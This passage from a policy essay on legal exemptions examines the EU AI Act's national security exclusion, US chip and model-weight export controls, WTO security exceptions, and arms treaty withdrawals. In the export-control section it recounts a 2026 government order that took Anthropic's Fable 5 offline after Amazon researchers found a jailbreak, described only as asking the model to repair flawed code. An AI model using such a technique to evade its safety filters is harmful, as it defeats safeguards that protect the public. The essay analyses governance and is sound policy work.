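An Austrian case was much closer to security work. A parliamentary committee was investigating possible political influence over the country's national security authority. As Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 106* recounts, a witness asked for anonymity, but parliament published his full name in the minutes. In January 2024, the judges ruled that such a committee must in principle follow the GDPR, unless its own activity in fact safeguards national security (CJEU's *A parliamentary committee of inquiry must in principle comply* (2024)). Overseeing a security agency is different from doing its job. To protect national security, a state can still restrict the witness's rights, but only under the conditions in Article 23 of the GDPR.

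These rulings kept the blanket exclusion narrow, so the conditional one covered more activities. Meanwhile, national governments had started to draft exclusions that judges would find harder to narrow. Verfassungsblog describes such exclusions in two laws drafted after *La Quadrature du Net I*, the 2020 ruling that duties imposed on private companies remain subject to EU law.

| Text | What it excluded | Private companies |
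|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the court reads it | States' own national security work | Not excluded |
| Governments' draft ePrivacy Regulation, 2021 | National security and defence activities | Excluded |
| Commission's AI Act proposal, 2021 | Military uses only | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, 2024 | Military, defence and national security uses | Excluded |

The ePrivacy Regulation was meant to replace the directive on confidential communications. The governments' draft of February 2021, four months after the ruling, excluded national security activities no matter who carried them out. That draft never became law, and the Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the whole proposal. But Article 2(3) of the AI Act has almost the same wording, and its exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved.

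Slovenia, which chaired the governments' negotiations in late 2021, wrote a compromise text that included a justification for excluding military uses. ECNL (2022) noted that the EU treaties seem to treat "military" and "defence" matters as potentially different. The distinction matters because each extra word in the final exclusion can cover projects that the others miss.

In September 2023, ECNL warned in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* that negotiators were considering similar exclusions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Both later included one. A Verfassungsblog post argues that the convention's version is particularly hard to justify, because the Council's own human rights convention has no exclusion for national security.

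The court's strict approach probably affected how governments worded the exclusion more than whether they wanted one. They had other reasons for wanting it, including the treaty article that reserves national security to them. The dates support the idea that the 2020 ruling led to the wider wording, but the Latvian judgment came after the ePrivacy draft, and the Austrian one came after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

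Broadening the exemption's wording may not have increased its use. Data protection law still applies when a security agency's AI system relies on personal data collected by a phone company or another private business. Verfassungsblog concludes that only systems using no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU, fall completely outside that law. Developers may also decide that a separate product for security agencies isn't worth building. Nobody outside the governments and companies involved can check whether use has grown, because exempt systems leave no record.

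### Who controls the boundary

The exemption for quarantine treatments, the clearest blanket exemption of the three, shrank slightly, while the whaling exemption, which had a condition attached, grew about twentyfold. The prediction that blanket exemptions grow is therefore too simple. The difference probably comes from who gains from using the exemption and who decides what it covers. A fumigator who uses more gas than a shipment needs gains nothing and pays for the extra gas. But a government can call a hunt "research", issue the permit itself, and get whales it could not otherwise catch.

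Even with methyl bromide, a government created the most questionable exempt use by classifying the fumigation of nursery soil as a quarantine use when no other country did. In the EU, the governments whose agencies benefit from the security exclusion also helped write it.

None of this proves that a conditional exemption would have done better in these cases. Japan might have left the whaling convention much earlier if an independent body had been required to approve each permit, and quarantine officials might have refused a treaty that made them apply for an exemption every year. The evidence on the security exclusion is the weakest, because it tracks words rather than activity.

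A national security exclusion for frontier AI would resemble research whaling more than quarantine fumigation, because the developers and agencies that benefit from the security label would also initially decide when it applies.

Unlike the AI Act, both environmental treaties made governments report their exempt activity, even where nobody had the power to refuse it. Those reports showed how fast Japan's catches grew and how much methyl bromide the quarantine exemption still allowed, and Australia used the whaling figures in court. A legislature that insists on a blanket exemption for security uses of AI could still require agencies to report the number of exempt models and the computing power used to train them each year, in confidence, to a regulator or parliamentary committee. Agencies could comply without revealing what any model was for.

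## When the government judges its own exception: export controls and trade law

Japan issued its own whaling permits, but an international court eventually examined them. American export controls get much less outside scrutiny. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides who gets a licence and hears most appeals against its own decisions. Its rules have covered advanced AI chips since 2022, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force two of the world's most capable AI models offline.

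### Exclusions, exceptions and licences

The controls apply to goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. They also cover transfers inside the United States that lawyers call deemed exports. For example, giving a foreign engineer in California a controlled design counts as exporting it to the engineer's home country.

Published information and fundamental research are outside the rules. This blanket exemption goes back to a dispute in the early 1980s, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open American science. In 1982, the Defense Department's objections led researchers to withdraw scores of papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. President Reagan settled the matter in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the government may stop researchers from publishing federally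 funded fundamental research only if it classifies the work or a statute provides for the restriction.

The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and the export rules use much the same definition. A university laboratory gets the exemption without applying, but loses it if the researchers agree to let a sponsor block publication for security reasons. The policy has lasted more than 40 years. The White House reaffirmed it in November 2001, less than two months after the September 11 attacks, when there must have been pressure to drop it. It has probably lasted partly because outsiders can easily check whether researchers are free to publish, whereas they can't check whether a secret project serves national security.

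Licence exceptions cover listed cases, such as taking equipment abroad temporarily. The exporter checks that the conditions are met and ships without asking BIS for permission. Under a stricter exception, added in 2023 for some less powerful AI chips, the exporter must notify BIS 25 days before shipping to China, and BIS can then require a licence.

Other controlled exports need a licence. The Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments review applications. Under the rules, they must often start from a presumption of approval or denial, which determines the outcome in many cases where the evidence is thin.

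An exporter who is refused can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but has little chance of getting into court. People normally sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress has exempted export controls from that act's sections on public comment and judicial review, under the U.S. Code's *§ 4821. Administrative procedure* (2024). Courts can still hear a claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The officials who apply these conditions therefore have something close to a blanket exemption from ordinary judicial review.

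### Chips and model weights since 2022

In August 2022, BIS told the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD by private letter that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. A public rule followed in October, with one threshold for computing performance and another for how fast chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version with slower connections. BIS rewrote the thresholds a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under them. Bright-line rules are easy to apply, as their supporters argue, but manufacturers can also work out from them exactly what they may sell.

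The Biden administration published its broadest rule, the AI diffusion rule, in January 2025, a week before leaving office. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with generous exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also introduced the first control on model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. A developer would have needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later chose.

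The rule did not cover open-weight models, because published information was already exempt and BIS judged that the models' benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one. Guarding a model's weights achieves little when rivals can download better ones. But the blanket exemption for open models would then have moved the boundary of the conditional exemption for closed ones. Each time a developer anywhere published the weights of a stronger model, the rule would have stopped covering some closed models, so the least cautious developer would have set the limit for everyone else.

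BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, so exporters never had to comply. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) quotes the official reason, that the rule "would have stifled American innovation". The control on closed weights ended with the rule.

The Trump administration then loosened the limits on chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. BIS had required a licence for Nvidia's H20 since April 2025, and in August officials began granting licences and asked for 15% of the revenue. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25%. A rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Under the rule, an independent American laboratory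 must test the chips, sales to China may not exceed half the volume sold in the United States, and the exporter must certify that American customers won't go short. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that Beijing discouraged its developers from buying H200s so that they would buy Chinese chips.

The laboratory test and the volume limit have some connection to security, but the revenue share has none. Like the penalty in the trade model discussed earlier, it selects exporters by their willingness to pay. It was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the export statute bans fees for licence applications. But Nvidia wanted the licences and had little reason to sue.

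The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightens the controls again. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes for AI. Advanced chips now need a licence if they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

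| Date | Change | Effect on the condition | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Letters on top chips for China | Tightened | The two recipients, within Commerce |
| October 2022 | Public rule with thresholds | Tightened | Exporters, by comment after it took effect |
| October 2023 | New thresholds, more countries | Tightened | Exporters, by comment |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Tightened for chips and closed weights; open weights excluded | Exporters, by comment and lobbying |
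| April 2025 | Letter on the H20 | Tightened | Nvidia, within Commerce |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule withdrawn | Dropped | Congress, by passing a law |
| August 2025 | H20 licences for a revenue share | Loosened | Congress, by passing a law |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Loosened | Congress, by passing a law |
| November 2026 | Data centres serving Chinese firms | Tightened | Exporters, by comment after it took effect |

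An exporter that dislikes a tighter rule can send comments, appeal or lobby. When officials loosen a rule, there is no refusal to appeal, and the people who might be harmed by a badly judged sale usually can't tell in advance that they are at risk.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Government testers had worked on Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that officials knew about the release in advance and did not object.

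On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, meaning to get around its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives this account of the next day:

- In the morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.
- At 1 p.m., by an Anthropic source's account, the government telephoned and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a "national security threat" without further details.
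- At about 5:30 p.m., the company received a letter imposing export controls.
- By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

In some lawyers' accounts, the 90-minute deadline came with the letter, but Fortune (2026) also reports that it came before the letter. If that is right, officials demanded a shutdown before they had issued any legal order.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, the same instrument BIS had used for chips in 2022. Such a letter confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. The first is a regulation on military intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies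 essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. Yet the licence requirement covered every foreign national anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, and the letter threatened criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody.

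The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it gave users something like a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also thought the government's response was out of proportion, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Commerce did not publish the evidence behind its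 decision.

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). He lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, computing power for joint research, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks.

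Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane, a law firm, represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is not a neutral observer.

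### What a reviewer would have asked

On paper, the order had to meet several conditions. The models had to pose an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence, and a foreigner's use of a model had to count as an export.

The second condition is doubtful. People who use Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers without ever seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model's technology. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face and thinks some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they help someone build a cyber weapon.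 But he doubts that remote use in general is an export, and notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. The November chip rule avoids this problem because it controls the chips that go into the data centre instead of treating a customer's access as an export.

A reviewer applying a necessity test would also have asked why a fear of Chinese and Russian spies required cutting off Canadians, when Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries. The reviewer might have asked whether a better filter would be enough. The outcome suggests it would have been, since Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic built one. That took about two weeks. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials believed, suspending the model in the meantime could have been justified, but a reviewer could have looked at the evidence within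 a day or two.

The questions about the order came from people who could not end it. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve of them, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade Commerce to restore access, and whether Commerce had followed the statute's process for consulting other agencies and the public. S&P Global (2026) reports that at a July hearing, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said there had been no interagency review and the law required none. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

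The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada. It asked a federal judge on 23 June to cancel the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act. It dropped the case once access returned, apparently before any ruling. Anthropic chose to negotiate, as HSF Kramer (2026) notes. This was sensible for a company losing customers every day, but it left the government's reading of the law untested.

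Five weeks later, one of the four House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have given Anthropic a right to ask for a hearing. But this order ended on day 18, probably before a judge could have reviewed it under the bill.

The power also affected companies that never received a letter. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary framework in Executive Order 14409. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this with the EU, where the AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law.

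The arrangement is odder still because the export rules exclude published information. On the ordinary reading, a developer exempts a model's weights by posting them for anyone to download, even though it can never recall them. Anthropic was the easier target because it kept its weights private and could switch the model off within hours. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and promoted it as free of borders.

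### The security exception in trade law

China challenged the October 2022 chip controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that December. The United States answered that national security was not a matter for trade judges, and the case stalled at consultations. That answer relies on Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which contains the self-judging clause quoted in the first section.

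Article XXI lets a government withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The self-judging clause, on action a government "considers necessary", applies only if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers duties under the UN Charter.

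Governments disagree about how much of the provision the words "it considers" cover. The words could apply only to whether the action is necessary, in which case a tribunal can still decide whether there is an emergency. The United States says they apply to the whole provision, so a tribunal has nothing to decide once a government invokes it.

The GATT's general exceptions, in Article XX, lack those two words. A government may restrict trade where "necessary" to protect human health, so judges decide whether a restriction is necessary. In 1990, a panel rejected Thailand's restrictions on imported cigarettes because advertising bans and warning labels on all cigarettes, including Thai ones, could have reduced smoking with less harm to trade.

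For seven decades no panel ruled on whether a government had used Article XXI properly. In 1949, Czechoslovakia complained about the predecessor of today's American export licensing system. The other members rejected the complaint, and one delegate said that "every country must be the judge in the last resort" of its own security. When Nicaragua challenged a US embargo in 1985, the United States agreed to a panel only if the panel did not examine its security claim.

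Yet governments rarely used the exception for ordinary protectionism. A government that stretched it had to expect its trading partners to do the same against its own exports. Sweden tried in 1975, when it limited shoe imports and argued that its army needed boots. Other members were openly sceptical, and Sweden dropped most of the limits within two years.

### Judges arrive, and the United States ignores them

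The first ruling came in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on the way to Central Asia, and argued that the panel had no right to examine its reasons. The United States supported that argument. The panel rejected it and worked through the clause roughly as follows:

1. The panel itself decides whether there was a war or emergency. An emergency means armed conflict or the threat of it, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. An ordinary political or economic dispute isn't enough.
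2. The government must have acted during that emergency.
3. The government may define its own essential security interests, but in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more it has to explain.
4. The action must be at least plausible as a way to protect those interests.
5. Whether the action is necessary is for the government to decide.

Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency and its limits on transit near the border were a plausible response. The panel did not ask whether a milder measure would have worked, so this test is much lighter than the one in the 90-day order. A government can still fail it if its security claim is a pretext. In 2020, another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had failed to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that was copying a Qatari sports channel. The panel accepted that the two countries were in a crisis, but saw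 no plausible link between tolerating piracy and protecting Saudi security.

The American metal tariffs of 2018 were a harder test. President Trump put tariffs of 25% on imported steel and 10% on imported aluminium, including metal from allies, arguing that dependence on foreign metal threatened national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey brought separate cases, and on 9 December 2022 the panels ruled for all four. They found that a worldwide surplus of steel, however damaging to American producers, was not an emergency in international relations. Later that month, another panel rejected an American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China".

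The Biden administration said that WTO panels had no authority over such questions and that it would keep the tariffs. It then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. While the deadlock lasts, a ruling under appeal has no legal effect. In June 2025, President Trump raised both tariffs to 50%.

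### When an unreviewed condition still restrains

These cases mostly support the claim that a condition that no one else reviews works like a blanket exemption for whoever holds the power. Lutnick decided for himself that the military intelligence condition applied to Fable 5, and American presidents decided for themselves that cheap steel was a security threat. The steel tariffs also show that having a reviewer isn't enough if the government can disregard its decisions.

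But the claim is too strong as a general rule. Before 2019, nobody effectively reviewed governments' use of Article XXI, yet most governments still used it sparingly because they feared others would do the same. That restraint works between trading partners that can retaliate, but an AI developer can't respond to the government with export controls of its own.

The June order met a different kind of resistance, from angry customers, security experts who objected in public, and members of both parties who asked for reasons. This pressure may well have shortened the suspension. The written condition helped because it let critics compare the narrow fear in Lutnick's letter with the order's worldwide scope, but they could do this only because news organisations had obtained the confidential letter. A small developer with few users might have had nobody to object on its behalf.

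An exemption from a safety rule would attract even less resistance, because a developer secretly excused from an evaluation would have no reason to complain, whereas Anthropic and its users knew at once that they had lost something. The 90-day order would be invalid if the minister ignored the reviewer's refusal, so the developer would still need the evaluation.

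## Do strict rules drive members out? Arms treaties and emergency derogations

A reviewer who refuses a government's request for an exemption protects the rule only while that government stays bound by it. In the escape-clause model described earlier, a government with no acceptable way to bend a rule will leave when the pressure gets high enough. Russia's invasion of Ukraine put that kind of pressure on some members of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Five governments have since left the treaty, and a sixth has tried to suspend it.

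### A ban with an exit but no exception

Members of the 1997 treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines (UNMAS, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*). Article 19 forbids reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A member may keep only the few mines it needs to develop and teach ways of finding and clearing them.

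The treaty is more flexible about old minefields. A member has ten years to clear its land, but can ask for up to ten more if it explains in detail why it needs them. The other members decide by majority vote, and the country can ask again later. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records twelve such requests at one meeting. Argentina got an extension to March 2029 for the same reason it had given before, that it does not control the land. These extensions are conditional exemptions that expire unless renewed, and renewal looks fairly routine, at least for Argentina.

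A country that thinks it needs mines has no such option. It can only withdraw under Article 20, which requires six months' notice and a full explanation that nobody can reject. If the country is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. This stops countries from leaving when they most want to lay mines. It may also encourage nervous governments to leave early, because they can't leave once an invasion has begun.

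The Ottawa Treaty's drafters knew that a strict treaty would have fewer members. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The Acronym Institute reports that the African states, about a third of the participants, insisted on an unambiguous and immediate ban. They got the ban, and the United States never joined. But 94 countries have since destroyed all their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). For years, even the main countries outside the treaty largely avoided using these mines.

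### Five departures

No country left the treaty in its first 26 years. Then five did so within two months of one another.

| Country | Gave notice | Left | A reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | It needed the widest possible choice of defences |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Nothing else could replace mines |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia, a non-member, had mined a member's land |
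| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | It had to be ready for a long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Russia was building up its forces |

Some of these explanations read like answers to the tests in a conditional exemption. Estonia called leaving a "limited and proportionate response" to the Russian threat in its notice, which the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025) reproduces. Latvia argued that mines were necessary because it had no substitute for them, according to the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025). A reviewer would have asked for evidence. The treaty already allows anti-vehicle mines and explosives that a soldier sets off remotely, so Latvia would have had to show why these were not enough. Estonia wrote only that its decision rests on an assumption that anti-personnel mines could help to slow an invasion.

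Lithuania's defence ministry said that once the country left the Ottawa Convention, it would start talks on buying or making mines (LRT, *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). By October 2026, Finland, which had also withdrawn, was planning to acquire a million landmines (Overton, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, 2026).

The ban has kept nearly all its members, so the departures don't show that it was too strict to survive a real threat. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports 162 remaining members, including three that joined while the five were leaving. The treaty therefore lost about 3% of its members, all of them neighbours of Russia or its ally Belarus. Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, has stayed. Its border is short and remote, so it may have less use for mines than Finland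 does, but its decision to stay shows that a threatening neighbour does not make departure inevitable.

The five governments also complained more about being bound by rules that did not bind Russia than about the lack of exceptions. "Effective disarmament cannot be one-sided", Poland told the other members in June 2025. An exception would have addressed this complaint only if it had let Poland hold the same weapons as Russia.

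### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine was already at war, so a withdrawal would not have taken effect until the fighting ended. On 18 July 2025, its government told the UN in a single sentence that it had suspended the treaty as of the previous day. According to Babel, Ukraine's parliament had voted to suspend it until Russia's aggression stopped completely.

The landmine ban treaty does not mention suspension. Human Rights Watch (2025) explains that Ukraine's legal argument relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after an unforeseen, fundamental change in circumstances. Ukraine said it had joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

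Human Rights Watch replies that the ban applies "under any circumstances", and that any country joining it could foresee fighting some kind of war. It adds that the Vienna Convention does not cover the outbreak of hostilities, so Ukraine cannot use Article 62. That rules out the legal basis Ukraine chose, but does not quite prove that no other exists. The withdrawal clause is stronger evidence against Ukraine, because making countries wait until the end of a war to withdraw would be pointless if they could suspend the treaty immediately.

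Five governments formally objected to the suspension, and in December 2025 the members' annual meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, affirmed that the treaty does not allow it. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* argues that accepting the suspension would have opened a "back door" for other countries at war. The Associated Press reports that the campaigners' annual survey, Landmine Monitor, has since found that Ukraine is using anti-personnel mines.

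The members kept the rule's meaning intact but could not make Ukraine follow it. Because Ukraine is still formally a member, counting only withdrawals would understate how much the treaty has weakened.

### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left another arms treaty, the 2008 convention that bans most cluster munitions. These weapons scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the President of the 12MSP* (2024) said Lithuania was the first state to denounce a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

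Lithuania had never owned or used cluster munitions, as the Lieber Institute's *When Security Prevails* notes. Its withdrawal notice, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), says the country joined early hoping its neighbours would follow. They did not, and Russia then used the weapons widely in Ukraine. Lithuania also argued that newer cluster munitions can destroy themselves and so leave fewer unexploded bombs.

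The convention already addressed that argument by excluding from its definition weapons with fewer than ten small bombs, if each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, aims at a single target, and has electronic systems to destroy or disable itself. Lithuania could have bought those weapons without leaving, but it wanted "a full spectrum of defensive tools", which an exception for safer weapons could not provide.

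The landmine withdrawals began less than four months after Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty. Lithuania's departure may have made the later ones easier, but all five governments also faced the same threat from Russia, so the timing is only weak evidence that it did.

### What a wartime exception would have cost

Supporters of flexible rules might say that the landmine treaty should have had a derogation for members under attack. Whether this would have kept the five members that left in the treaty depends on what the derogation would have allowed.

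| Possible exception | Finland, preparing for war | Ukraine, at war | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines allowed only while under attack | Little use, because it would start with no stock | Could use mines it still had or could get | Members could lay mines where civilians are fleeing |
| Stockpiling allowed in peacetime, use while under attack | Would meet most of its stated need | Could use its stock | Every member could keep an arsenal |
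| Either of these, if the other members agree | Depends on the vote | Depends on the vote, which might come too late | A country that loses the vote may leave anyway |

The first exception would probably have kept only Ukraine within the rules. The other five were at peace and wanted to buy mines and train soldiers before a war started. The second exception might have kept all six, but it would have made destroying stockpiles, the treaty's biggest achievement, voluntary for every member.

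Other members would have used the exception too. Thailand and Cambodia, both members, clashed along their border in 2025, and mines injured Thai soldiers. The survey could not confirm who had laid the mines. With a wartime exception, whoever laid them could have claimed self-defence, and the argument would have shifted to who started the fighting.

A time limit would also help less here than it does for most derogations. When an order to detain people expires, the government can release them, but a mine laid on day 89 of a 90-day derogation is still in the ground on day 91. The Associated Press reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians.

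Frontier AI would raise both problems. A government that expects to need a powerful military model has to start training it before an attack, so an emergency exemption from a treaty limit on training would come too late. And anyone who copies an unevaluated model's parameters during an exemption will still have the copy after the exemption expires.

### Submarine fuel and the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has kept nearly all its members, although it limits a much more powerful weapon. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. They also accept safeguards, meaning accounting rules and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in peaceful activities. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, first in 1993 and finally in 2003.

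The treaty bans nuclear explosives, but it does not ban every military use of nuclear material. Some governments, including Italy and the Netherlands, wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state take fuel for a naval reactor out of inspection. It works like this:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that it has not promised to use this material only for peaceful purposes, and that it will not use it to make nuclear weapons while safeguards are off.
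2. The state and the IAEA agree an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total amount and composition of the material outside safeguards.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but only on matters such as timing and reporting. The agency cannot demand classified information about the submarine or decide whether the country needs one. Paragraph 14 is therefore a conditional exemption without a necessity test.

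No state had used it when Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Canada had considered nuclear submarines in the late 1980s but dropped the idea. Under AUKUS, Australia is to buy American submarines from the early 2030s and later build others to a British design. Their reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Outside analysts estimate that one submarine carries roughly half a tonne of fuel, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. One reactor could thus hold material for about 20 bombs, and inspectors can't visit the submarine while it is on patrol.

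Australia has tried to reduce the risk in ways paragraph 14 does not require. It promised to take the reactors as sealed units and not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Removing uranium from a sealed reactor would be difficult and probably noticeable. Australia began negotiating its arrangement with the IAEA in 2023. China objects that paragraph 14 was never meant for transfers of weapons-grade uranium from nuclear-armed states, and wants all IAEA members to have a say.

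James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2021 that the main danger of the Australian arrangement was the precedent. A later government could claim to want submarines, withdraw uranium from inspection and use the time to build a weapon. Brazil has been developing a nuclear submarine for decades and has opened its own talks with the IAEA. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it planned naval reactors, and President Trump approved South Korea's submarine plans in late 2025. The Australian arrangement will influence what these governments can ask for, much as the first court decision on an emergency power influences later ones.

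It is hard to say whether paragraph 14 helped keep countries in the NPT. It probably made the treaty easier for some countries to accept at the start, but no country used it for half a century, and members had stronger reasons to stay, including American security guarantees and access to nuclear technology. It would not have kept North Korea, which wanted nuclear weapons, the one thing the treaty bans absolutely.

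An AI treaty could adopt the reporting part. A government might exclude a military model from evaluation but tell an international body how much computing power was used to train it. Inspectors would have more trouble making sure that the model stayed in military use, because a model, unlike uranium, can be copied.

### Nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes

Article V of the NPT contains another exemption. In the 1960s, engineers in the United States and the Soviet Union hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours or release natural gas. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons did not want to miss the benefits, so Article V promised that nuclear-armed states would make peaceful explosions available to them at low cost.

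This exemption had a sensible safeguard. A country without nuclear weapons could ask a nuclear-armed state for an explosion but could not build the device itself, because a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a bomb. The nuclear-armed state would keep control of the device throughout.

No country ever obtained a peaceful nuclear explosion through Article V of the NPT. The United States carried out 27 tests in its own programme before ending it in the 1970s, and the Soviet Union set off more than 120 peaceful explosions by 1988. Radioactive contamination and poor economics made the idea unattractive. India, which had not joined the NPT, also damaged the idea in 1974 by calling its first nuclear test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". India chose the label for its own test, as Japan did for its research whaling.

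The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. It has never entered into force, but in 2000 the NPT's members agreed to interpret Article V in light of it. They could close the exemption with little political difficulty because no industry or agency in their countries depended on it. This is a good reason to review an exemption before anyone depends on it. Paragraph 14 had no such dependents until 2021, but closing it now would mean taking submarines away from Australia.

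### When human rights treaties bend

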